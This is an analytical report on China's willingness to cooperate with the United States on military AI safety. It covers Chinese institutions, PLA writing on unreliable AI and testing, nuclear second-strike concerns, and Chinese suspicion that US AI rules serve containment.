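# China's willingness to cooperate with the United States on military AI safety

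## What is being proposed, and who speaks for China

China and the United States are both building artificial intelligence into their armed forces. Experts from the two countries have met since 2019 to discuss the dangers, and the two governments held their first official talks on AI in 2024. People still disagree about how far China would go in working with the United States to make military AI safer.

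Two navies patrolling the same strait might each use software that identifies ships from camera and radar images. If one navy's software mislabeled a passenger ferry as a warship approaching at speed, the crew would have a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. If they fired and the ferry belonged to the other country, that country's leaders would have to decide whether it was an error or an attack. Each navy would therefore be safer if the other's software did not make that mistake. Data for building such software already exists. Gupta and Reddie (2024) examined Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin that labels critical components on American and allied destroyers, and replicated a state-of-the-art image-recognition model on it.

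Rivals might cooperate on safety because each suffers when the other's weapons fail, and a failure may be mistaken for a deliberate act. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a government could easily take the other side's misclassification for deliberate hostility, with little time to find out. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a hypothetical collision between two countries' autonomous drone ships and argues that talks would help each side tell accidents from intended acts. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*,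 uses this precedent to show that a state may want even its adversary to have certain safety technologies, though in 2024 AI had no equivalent to share.

### The basic terms

Military AI safety means keeping AI in weapons, command and decision support reliable, predictable and under human control. Proposals for the official dialogue that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 mostly concern broader AI safety problems, such as commercial models that behave unexpectedly or cyberattacks by criminals.

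Test and evaluation (T&E) is the set of trials and measurements a military uses to decide whether a system works well enough to field and keep in use. Many documents use the term TEVV, which adds verification and validation. For the ship recogniser, T&E would establish how often it confuses ferries with frigates, in what weather and at what range, and what the crew does when it is wrong. AI is harder to test than a gun or a conventional radar. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which summarises a paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, gives several reasons: these systems learn from data that may be skewed, their workings are opaque, and they can change after deployment. Earlier test results may not apply to a system that has changed.

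Track 1 talks are between governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial and involve scholars and former officials, who can speak more freely because their statements don't commit their governments. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting their arms.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. The American glossary in Brookings (2024), which has a parallel Chinese one, distinguishes command, the authority to tell someone what to do, from control, the act of telling them. Control depends on communication, so a false reading or a broken link can do damage even where a human keeps the final say.

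### Forms of cooperation, from least to most demanding

1. Shared principles. Both governments state the same rule, for instance that human beings must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. Neither has to show the other anything.
2. Shared vocabulary. Experts write down what each side means by "autonomous weapon" or "loss of control", so that a later agreement does not rest on a mistranslation.
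3. Incident notification. One side tells the other quickly that an AI system has malfunctioned, which means admitting a fault. Xiao would begin with designated contact points in the relevant agencies. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Chinese analysts told the South China Morning Post that they expected the leaders to concentrate on issues such as channels of this kind for military AI.
4. Exchange of testing policy. Each military hands over the rules by which it tests, such as the criteria for deciding how rigorous a trial must be, and keeps the results to itself. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, listed an exchange of "select information" about testing among the possible early topics for talks.
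5. Parallel or joint exercises. Each military rehearses the same accident on its own and compares notes afterwards, or the two rehearse it together. Diplomats cannot do this alone; serving officers have to take part.
6. Joint testing. Technicians from both sides run trials on a system, or on a common set of test images, and see the errors together.

The steps are ordered roughly by how much each reveals. A list of the conditions in which a recognition system mistakes a ferry for a warship is useful for safety, but an enemy could use it to disguise a warship as a ferry. The Zhousidun study shows how much an outsider can learn from a dataset alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which covers technical safety work in general, weighed such risks across four areas and found that verification mechanisms and protocols may be well suited to cooperation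 between rivals. The think tank IAPS has warned that even unofficial (Track 2) meetings might spread knowledge of how to build AI with greater offensive capability.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) presents "AI safety in parallel" as a modest but vital approach. It avoids most of the bargaining. As Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains it, neither side makes its own testing or safeguards conditional on the other's doing the same. Each navy in the strait would test its ship recogniser because it needs a good one, and would tell the other something about how it tests.

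American sceptics object that any agreement would constrain the United States more than China, and Beijing's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal lends the objection some support. CNAS concedes the record but replies that Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can press for responsible conduct without accepting new limits on American capabilities. That reply seems right for principles and policy documents but is weaker for joint testing, where the main drawback is disclosure.

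### The two meanings of *anquan*

Chinese technical writing uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao 2026), a proposal from Wuhan University for clarifying the usage, distinguishes the two by the direction of harm. Safety concerns damage a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns damage that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. For example, a ship recogniser has a safety problem if it fails in fog, and a security problem if it fails because an enemy has tampered with its training data.

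The ambiguity can affect engineering as well as conversation. Zhao describes a self-driving car whose developers claim to have dealt with every identified hazard, even though an attacker could still install a false software update. Reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for evidence about attackers. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保) for security, without changing the titles of existing laws and standards.

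*Anquan* also has a political meaning. In party usage, state security includes consolidating the Communist Party's hold on power, as Hellström explains in *Security*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary. China's first AI regulations required "*anquan* evaluations" of algorithms, which according to Sheehan aimed to stop politically sensitive and otherwise unlawful content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key aspects of the state's view "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. So an American and a Chinese negotiator could sign the same sentence about cooperating on AI *anquan* while the American has in mind preventing errors such as mislabelling a ferry and the Chinese negotiator has in mind protection from foreign interference.

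Context often settles the meaning of *anquan*. In July 2024 a party plenum, a meeting of the top leadership, called for oversight of AI *anquan*. Because the clause appeared near disaster relief, drug safety and biosafety, Sheehan concluded that it referred to large-scale threats to public safety, not to censoring chatbots. The clause was not about weapons either.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its counterpart. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* treats the American renaming as a change of policy and not just of name, on the grounds that "safety" implies a shared vulnerability and "security" an advantage to maximise. Chinese uses *anquan* for both words, so the British change is not visible in Chinese translation.

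### Who can commit China to what

Xi Jinping heads the party, the state and the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so only he can make a promise that binds both diplomats and generals. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies involved on both sides, argues that a leader's endorsement yields only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies with the right skills and authority follow it up.

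For weapons, those agencies are the commission and the PLA. Only they can release a test procedure, send officers to an exercise or report that a drone ship has gone astray. Under Mao's dictum that "the party controls the gun", which Xi has reaffirmed, the chain of command bypasses the civilian ministries. The PLA has stayed out of the official AI talks but follows the technology closely. Since 2018, the commission's science and technology arm has run groups that watch for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users.

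The commission has also shrunk. On 28 August 2026 China removed two generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, after disciplinary investigations. That left Xi and one general as the only active members of a body that once had seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, joined the Politburo in October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Associated Press' *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) identifies him as the commission's vice chairman. American officers therefore have few counterparts with the authority to agree to anything.

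China's defence ministry handles the PLA's public statements and foreign contacts but does not command forces. It can announce or call off a meeting between the two militaries, but a pledge about how China tests its weapons would have to come from the Central Military Commission.

The foreign ministry speaks for China on military AI in international forums. In September 2025, its vice minister Ma Zhaoxu warned the UN Security Council about lethal autonomous weapons, as the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* reported. The ministry can commit China to principles, cast its votes and sign declarations, but the Asia Society says it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the PLA.

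The commerce ministry became involved through the trade talks. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the party-run newspaper Global Times, reported the ministry spokesman's announcement in September that the two countries had held an AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The ministry can use export controls as leverage, although higher bodies can intervene in sensitive cases. The ministry has no authority over the armed forces.

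State think tanks and universities cannot make commitments on China's behalf, but they can influence its policy. The foreign ministry relies on outside experts, including a Tsinghua institute whose honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister. Sheehan judges that senior academics often have more influence on policy in China than in the United States. The Asia Society and Xiao both describe an "expertise-authority gap" in the two countries, where the people who understand advanced AI models lack the power to make decisions about them. The problem is slightly different in military AI, because the PLA has both the systems and the authority over them but does not take part in the discussions.

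### What each kind of source is worth

Stokes told Congress in 2024 that China's military uses of AI were still largely secret. Outsiders therefore have to judge China's willingness to cooperate largely from what its officials, officers and scholars say in public, and some of these speakers have much more authority than others.

| Source | Good evidence of | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A leader's readout (the official summary of a meeting) | A position the top leader has authorised | Who will carry it out, and whether the Chinese and English texts mean the same |
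| A spokesman's remark | The ministry's line on that day | Whether the PLA or other ministries will follow it |
| A PLA journal article | Problems that officers may discuss in print | Whether commanders agree, or would discuss them with Americans |
| A scholar's op-ed | What an informed person thinks Beijing might accept | Whether any official has approved it |

The readout is the strongest evidence of willingness, followed by the spokesman's remark. But a readout is one government's account of a conversation, and a point is much stronger evidence when it appears in both countries' readouts. When Beijing announced the AI dialogue of May 2026 as a formal result of the summit, Washington had issued no matching statement.

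Articles in PLA journals are harder to interpret. Officers write them largely for other officers, so the articles can show what worries the military, and therefore why it might want to cooperate, but contain almost nothing about whether it would talk to the United States. An op-ed in English has the opposite bias, because its writer wants foreigners to believe that a deal is possible. It can still be frank, as when Xiao wrote that Beijing had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the new dialogue, a criticism that a ministry spokesman would be unlikely to make.

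The same statement can also carry more weight when a more senior official makes it. In 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control. Sheehan treats that text as soft law from a single ministry, not as proof of what the leadership thought. Xi included the same demand in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and repeated it in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. By then it was clearly national policy, though still a principle without a procedure for carrying it out. China's later actions are better evidence than any of these texts, especially whether its officers attend meetings and whether anyone answers when the United States calls.

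## What Chinese military and strategic writers say about unreliable AI

Chinese officers and defence engineers describe many of the same problems with military AI that worry the Pentagon: opaque models, scarce data, sensors that an enemy can fool, and trials too limited to catch errors. They mostly discuss these problems as obstacles to winning wars. Most of the published proposals for working on them with the United States come from civilian scholars, and one of the most detailed appears in an article that also urges a Chinese military build-up.

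### What the PLA wants from AI

The PLA describes its modernisation in three stages. Mechanization means fielding modern ships, aircraft and vehicles, and informatization means linking them through networks. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI, which is supposed to sort the large amount of data that results, speed up decisions and let weapons operate with less human help. According to Stokes, China decided in 2020 that by 2027 it would advance all three stages together. Xi wants the PLA to "basically complete" its modernisation by 2035 and to become a "world-class" military by mid-century.

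Neither date has public criteria for success. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) notes that the PLA has issued no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and that definitions of the term remain deliberately vague.

The appeal of AI to the PLA is clearer. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, found that the official newspaper PLA Daily ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. The PLA is also buying AI tools, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of its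 requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 to identify which ones it wants for command, intelligence and targeting.

The warnings about unreliable AI appear in a literature that strongly favours the technology. Most of the writers Bresnick read also thought the United States was ahead, so they had reason to fear delay as well as malfunction.

### Who has surveyed the literature

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed journal articles because high-level plans are a poor guide to practice and sceptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". Bresnick, a CSET researcher, later did a second survey. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, covered PLA Daily.

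| Survey | Texts | Published | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 journal articles | 2016–2020 | PLA officers, defence engineers and academics |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 of them studied closely | 2020–2022 | Of the 59: 20 by PLA affiliates, 16 by defence-industry authors, 12 by academics at non-PLA universities, 11 by others or unknown |
| Takagi | About 370 articles on military theory | 2023 | PLA Daily |
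| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal articles and news pieces | January 2024–July 2025 | 16 journals, PLA Daily and state television |

Nobody has published the share of articles that raise safety concerns. The closest figure comes from Bresnick, who found that 59 of 130 articles, or 45 per cent, discuss barriers to fielding military AI. Some of those barriers, such as narrow bandwidth or second-rate sensors, have little to do with safety, so the true share could be well below 45 per cent.

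### The faults they describe

Some of the Chinese writers Bresnick cites describe almost the same problem as the ship recogniser that mistakes a ferry for a warship. They write that the sea is a difficult environment for sensors and that military and civilian ships are hard to tell apart in crowded waters.

Lack of data makes military AI less reliable. China has little combat data for training models because it has not fought a war in more than four decades. Exercises are less intense than battle, so a system trained on them may behave differently in combat. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still keeps some data on paper and seldom digitises it. Even a war would only partly solve the problem, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label afterwards what each sensor detected.

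Wang and colleagues found the same complaint a few years later, especially about underwater operations and complex air combat. The Chinese researchers they read propose common measurement standards, algorithms that can learn from small samples, and synthetic data. Synthetic data has a weakness for safety purposes, since a simulation contains only the situations somebody thought to simulate.

Chinese writers also distrust models whose reasoning they cannot follow. A deep neural network classifies an image through a very long series of calculations, but the operator sees only the result. Bresnick found that some writers called this "black-box problem" a main bottleneck for AI, and others warned against using opaque algorithms in nuclear command or early warning. One article argued that unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely.

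Chinese writers pay at least as much attention to deception. An enemy can feed a recognition system adversarial samples (inputs designed to make it err) or contaminate its training data. Zeng and Li, two Chinese analysts cited by Wang and colleagues, warned in 2024 of fake signals, maps and videos made to mislead the PLA's systems. They expected AI to "change the nature of the fog of war" rather than lift it. Scholars at the PLA's Army Research Institute have built a framework for rating how vulnerable the PLA's various AI systems are.

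Much of this is what Zhao calls security rather than safety, and a military would probably be least willing to discuss that part with a rival.

Chinese writers also worry about how people use AI systems. AI speeds up combat and leaves less time to check its output, which people tend to accept. Articles in the PLA press warn of "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the patterns the system has picked out. Researchers are concerned about hallucinations, and about errors so unlike human ones that people don't think to look for them. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argued that because a model cannot take responsibility for an action, its users must understand its limits and settle in advance who is accountable.

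The PLA has a particular reason to take unreliable AI seriously. It has long criticised its officers for "five incapables", including an inability to judge a situation independently or to handle surprises. Officers with those weaknesses will struggle to overrule an AI system that presents its advice as certain. Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to turn to more advanced AI to remedy these weaknesses, which would give AI advice to the officers least able to question it.

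They found no PLA journal articles devoted to making AI "politically reliable", although civilian regulators had been working on rules for AI-generated content. They suggest this may be because the PLA assumes its systems will conform. The military literature is mostly about whether the equipment works, and most of it would be familiar to American engineers. Bresnick judged that Chinese writers' doubts about AI's trustworthiness were largely in line with the Pentagon's.

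### Chinese work on testing

The Chinese writers Bresnick reviewed generally agree that a military needs testing and evaluation before it can trust an intelligent weapon or know how well it fights, and they are openly dissatisfied with China's. No one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Trials are expensive and can be dangerous, and it is hard to evaluate how intelligent a system is. China also lacked agreed standards for such tests, and one complaint was that developers were building combat systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions".

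Chinese writers suggest practical remedies. Some want standard datasets for evaluating AI-enabled missiles, so that different designs are tested on the same images. Others want dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment, better simulation, and written standards for drone swarms and for teams of humans and machines. Several insist on testing in layers, because parts that work alone can fail together. A maker would first test a single drone, then the sensors and communications links it depends on, and finally the whole swarm.

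Chinese institutes and companies would do all of this work. Bresnick records no author who proposes doing any of it with the United States. It is Bresnick who suggests that the two countries might discuss "standards for testing and evaluating AI-enabled military systems", and who warns that binding agreements would be hard to reach.

Still, the complaints bear on what China might want from such a discussion. A military that lacks test standards could learn a good deal by reading another's, but it would have less to offer in return and might not want to admit it. An exchange of testing policy could therefore appeal more to Chinese engineers than to diplomats, and American officials might reasonably ask what they would gain. The articles date from 2020 to 2022, and the PLA may have filled some of the gaps since.

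### Escalation and loss of control

The surveys disagree about whether military writers see the larger dangers. Bresnick found that most of the scholars cited feared AI would damage strategic stability, the condition in which neither nuclear power has much reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI agents acting outside human control.

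Their search methods probably explain part of the difference. Bresnick searched for seven pairs of keywords, six of which combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability. Such a search finds people who already think about escalation. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on technical journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Acta Automatica Sinica*, where an engineer improving a guidance algorithm has no particular reason to mention nuclear war.

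In July 2021 PLA Daily, the army's own newspaper, published an article entitled "Artificial Intelligence: A Key Variable for Global Strategic Stability", which Yuan (2026) cites in *China and AI-Military Integration*. Takagi found that in 2023 the newspaper's contributors discussed risks including unintended escalation and loss of human control. The engineering journals rarely discuss these risks.

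Wang and colleagues do not claim to know why PLA researchers have recently published so little on unreliable AI. The researchers may lack interest, underrate the risk, write about it only in classified or internal journals, or leave it to civilians. Each explanation would call for a different American approach. If officers underrate the danger, raising it in unofficial talks could help, as Wang and colleagues suggest. If they discuss it only internally, the obstacle is that they need permission to speak openly.

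### The second-strike argument

Civilian strategists write about escalation at length, and many of them think the danger comes from American AI that works well. Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University make this argument in full in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025).

1. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Its deterrent therefore depends on a second strike, which means that enough missiles must survive an attack to hit back.
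2. The missiles survive largely because an attacker cannot find them all. Some move about on land and others are in submarines.
3. AI can sift satellite images, drone video and sensor signals far faster than human analysts can. It could turn them into a constantly updated picture of where the launchers are.
4. The United States could then destroy more of China's force in a first strike. AI would also improve American missile defences, which would have fewer surviving missiles to stop.
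5. As the expected retaliation shrinks, so does the penalty for striking first. In a crisis Washington would have more reason to attack.

The two effects multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that China has 100 missiles, an attacker can find and destroy 40 of them, and missile defences stop a tenth of the rest. China can land 54. If AI raises the number destroyed to 80 and lets the defences stop half of the rest, China can land 10.

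Ding and Jiang expect China to respond by making its missiles more mobile and better at penetrating defences, and by developing ways to blind or jam American surveillance. That would give the United States reasons to build more in turn. They also say inspections could do little to reassure either side, because military AI is largely software, which can sit in ordinary data centres and changes quickly. An inspector who gained access might not understand it.

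Their evidence that American AI can already do all this is uneven. One example is a University of Missouri project that trained software to spot suspected Chinese air-defence missile sites in satellite images, which is a different task from following a mobile launcher or a submarine. Another is Pathfinder, a system that helps North American air defence analyse sensor data, but its demonstrated ability was tracking small drones. The argument is stronger as a forecast. Even so, according to Yuan, many other Chinese experts accept the risk to second-strike forces but expect overall stability to hold, because nuclear states protect their weapons by hardening, hiding and duplicating them.

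### Whether this makes cooperation more attractive

The second-strike argument makes cooperation on much of military AI less attractive to China. If American surveillance software often mistakes a decoy for a missile launcher, that error protects China, and Chinese experts would not want to help correct it. The PLA also would not want to reveal which images confuse its own software, since that might show how it hides its forces.

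Secrecy is also an old habit that has helped protect China's nuclear arsenal. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* explains that China long kept so few long-range nuclear weapons that it relied on "quantitative ambiguity", or doubt about their number, to help them survive. As its arsenal grows, China may depend less on this doubt and have less to lose from disclosure.

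But Ding and Jiang also describe a second route to war, in which AI fails. They write that commanders under pressure hand more of the work to machines, and cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that cut the time for a decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, and Israeli operators in Gaza who did little more than approve the choices of a targeting system called Lavender. A human may keep the formal power to launch nuclear weapons and still depend on a machine's assessment of what is happening. That assessment may be wrong because there is little data on nuclear crises to train a model on, because some bases hold both nuclear and conventional weapons, or because an enemy has forged radar signals. China could be the victim of such a mistake, so it benefits if American warning systems are reliable.

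The two routes call for cooperation on different things. China has good reason to want American early warning and nuclear command to be free of error, but also to hope that the American systems that track its missiles make mistakes. Both use similar image recognition and data fusion techniques, so a general exchange on making recognition software reliable would make early warning and nuclear command more reliable but would also harm China by helping the United States track its missiles.

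Ding and Jiang's proposals stay mostly within these limits. They suggest that the two governments jointly commit to strict testing and verification of the relevant weapons, so that the weapons behave as expected in every likely use. They also propose better hotlines, advance notice of sensitive operations, and unofficial or semi-official talks. Finally, they want a shared promise to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, a principle Biden and Xi had already affirmed in Lima, and an understanding that neither side will try to trick the other's nuclear AI systems.

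The testing commitment is the most relevant of these, and it requires little disclosure. Each side would test its own weapons, without exchanging procedures or holding common trials. The commitment is far less specific than the 22 testing practices that an international group of experts published in 2024. According to the paper's discussion of inspections, neither side could easily check whether the other had kept its word. The commitment might still be worth having, since each military has its own reasons to test, but it would do little to reassure anyone who already suspected cheating.

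These proposals also come last in the article, after advice that China improve its ability to fight with AI and then promote global rules that would restrain the United States. The authors argue that part of the build-up is a safety measure because better Chinese warning and command systems would give leaders more time and more accurate information. American planners would probably notice the new capability before the safety benefit.

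Other civilian scholars have similar worries but give different advice. Liu and Li (2024) argue in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, an article on AI in American military strategy, that AI will weaken nuclear deterrence. Their abstract recommends that China watch closely and prepare. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, on AI rivalry under Trump, see considerable room for China and the United States to cooperate on safety governance, technical standards and stopping the spread of intelligent weapons. Xiao, in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection from CISS, her centre at Tsinghua, calls for joint discussion of AI evaluation and safety testing, and separately for confidence-building in military AI.

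### What the defence ministry says

The defence ministry's public statements are about human control and American behaviour, and contain almost nothing about testing. On 11 March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, answered a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), he said all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. He warned that unrestricted military use, and giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death", would weaken accountability and risk "technological runaway".

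This was established policy. A government white paper on arms control had used nearly the same words about human control in November 2025. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang Tianjiao notes that it was the first such paper to give a chapter to fields such as outer space, cyberspace and AI, and takes this as a sign that China wants a more active role in arms control.

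Jiang Bin's fears about runaway technology overlap with those in the PLA journals, but he used them to criticize the United States, while the journals discuss China's own weak data and poor tests. As a remedy, he offered to work with other countries through the United Nations and did not mention bilateral talks. He was answering a question that invited criticism of Washington, so the omission does not rule such talks out. A PLA social media account had similarly criticized the United States in 2025, when it attacked Google for loosening its limits on military AI and warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box".

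### How far to trust these texts

Censorship may lead authors to hold back their doubts, and the state can remove whole publications. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treated a recommendation, such as a call for standard test data, as a sign that China lacked the thing recommended. This approach is sensible, but it may overstate China's weaknesses, since researchers everywhere recommend more of what they study.

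Censorship also makes it harder to interpret the absence of proposals for cooperation. A Chinese officer who thought the PLA should compare test procedures with the Americans would take a risk by publishing the idea. His silence is therefore weak evidence that he opposes it and better evidence that nobody senior has made it safe to discuss.

Few of these writers can speak for the commanders who would have to approve an exchange. Many of the writers Bresnick studied were not affiliated with the PLA, and those who were may not have known about its latest systems or been allowed to describe them. Bresnick makes no claim about their influence. Wang and colleagues could often read only abstracts and could not reliably tell important articles from routine ones.

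Some of the strategic articles also came from projects with domestic sponsors. Shanghai's social science planning programme supported Ding and Jiang's project on AI in American nuclear weapons, and Liu and Li's article came from an Education Ministry project on modernising China's national security system. Such sponsors are likely to welcome a careful account of an American threat and advice on how to meet it. They have less obvious reason to fund a proposal for a joint promise on testing, so its inclusion in Ding and Jiang's article is slightly better evidence of what the two writers think than the call for a build-up, though an academic risks little by ending with an appeal for dialogue.

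## The American declaration of 2023 and the charge that US rules serve containment

Ding and Jiang want both governments to commit to strict testing of their AI weapons. The United States published such a commitment in February 2023, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, but China has not endorsed it. The declaration sets out ten measures for armed forces that build or use AI. States should give each system a well-defined use, test it rigorously throughout its life, train its operators to understand its limits, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee the most consequential applications. Endorsing states also promise to announce their commitment and release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. The declaration is not a treaty and provides for no inspections, calling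 only for systems that a state's own defence personnel can audit.

Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) reports that fifty-eight states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. They had held one plenary meeting, in Washington, and formed three working groups, one of them on testing and safeguards. The process stopped with the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The United States still called itself the "gold standard" for military AI in its *Explanation of vote* against a UN resolution in October 2025, and its diplomats say they welcome engagement outside the UN. But the Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and limits AI only to "any lawful use". If China endorsed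 the declaration now, it would be joining a process that Washington has let lapse.

### The containment argument

Many Chinese writers suspect that American rules for AI are part of an effort to hold China back. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Washington restricts chips and other technology in the name of security. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, lists tighter export controls, investment screening, limits on technology transfer, and the placing of Chinese firms on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that American suppliers need a licence to sell to.
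2. Washington treats AI as a race that it must win. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, points to official documents that call for "winning the AI race" and present AI as decisive for future military superiority.
3. Washington writes the rules with its allies first. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, argues that the United States prefers "small-circle" rules within its alliances and does not want to draft standards with countries such as China. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises Jin's article in English.
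4. American safety norms are therefore a way to preserve the American lead and make China look irresponsible. Jin writes that Washington portrays itself as a "responsible user of AI", shifts pressure onto its competitors, and uses "the banner of rules" to contain them.

Neither writer was discussing the Political Declaration in particular. Jin was explaining why both countries had declined to sign a different text at a summit in Spain in February 2026. Xiao is also more careful than Jin. She reports that China "widely perceives" the US-led framework as exclusive and believes it hides an intent to contain China, but she does not quite say that the belief is correct.

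Chinese officials make parts of the same case. At the UN in October 2025, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, set out the country's principles for military AI and then urged countries to lift excessive export controls, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* points out that China's arms control white paper of November 2025 also puts technology controls in the same chapter as AI. The commerce ministry uses harsher language. In July 2026 it called threats of sanctions against Chinese AI companies "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), and in September it accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Both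 remarks were about commercial models, so they show how the ministry sees American technology policy but do not directly address weapons.

### Xiao Qian's account of American policy

Xiao writes that relations between China and the United States on AI have worsened. For much of the past decade, Chinese and American researchers attended the same conferences and discussed algorithms, safety and ethics. Those exchanges led to an early consensus on "meaningful human control". American officials then began to treat AI less as a general-purpose technology and more as a core technology of national competition, and finally as a national security priority. Xiao considers this a structural change that will outlast any one president.

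She explains it as a security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. When a state takes steps to protect itself, other states cannot be sure of its intentions and respond in kind, and everyone ends up less secure. China's rapid rise, its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan and its Belt and Road investments made American policymakers fear that their country would lose its leading position. They responded with controls and with technology alliances among like-minded countries, a policy known as "small yards with high fences". People in China then saw this as an attempt to deny their country its legitimate right to technological progress.

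Xiao's theory is milder than Jin's, because in a security dilemma neither side needs to be acting in bad faith. American officials could have restricted chips because they feared the PLA and also sincerely wanted every military to test its weapons. Xiao's account explains well why Chinese officials would distrust an American text on responsible AI, but it doesn't show that the text was a trick.

She also thinks the two countries have different ideas about trust. In Western security policy, rules and transparency are supposed to build trust gradually. Chinese diplomats more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation, and they may judge institutionalised cooperation in a sensitive field too risky without it. If she is right, the offer to share best practices with endorsing states was badly suited to China, because Chinese officials would have wanted the trust first.

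In September 2026 Xiao wrote that Washington was expressing interest in talks on shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls. To improve the chances of those talks, she suggested avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting and toning down the language of rivalry, but she did not ask Washington to lift existing controls first.

### The evidence for it

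The timing supports the suspicion. The United States imposed broad controls on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly on the grounds that China was using them to modernise its armed forces. It launched the declaration four months later. It tightened the chip controls in October 2023 and relaunched the declaration the following month. The United States was therefore trying to deny the PLA the hardware for military AI while asking China to endorse its rules for using military AI responsibly. Chinese officials could easily have seen the controls and the declaration as parts of one policy.

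The choice of forum also supports the charge. The declaration appeared at a summit in The Hague where China recommended working through the UN, as South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported. The relaunch came as the United States hosted an Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that the supporters included many American allies but not China. Vergun (2023), writing for the Pentagon's own news service in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, said the United States was "leading global efforts to build strong norms". Under the text, the endorsing states also decide among themselves whether to add further measures.

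Some recent American statements come close to what Jin alleges. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House wanted to shape global AI norms by maintaining the country's technological superiority. That position concerned AI in general, but it links American influence over the rules to the American lead quite directly.

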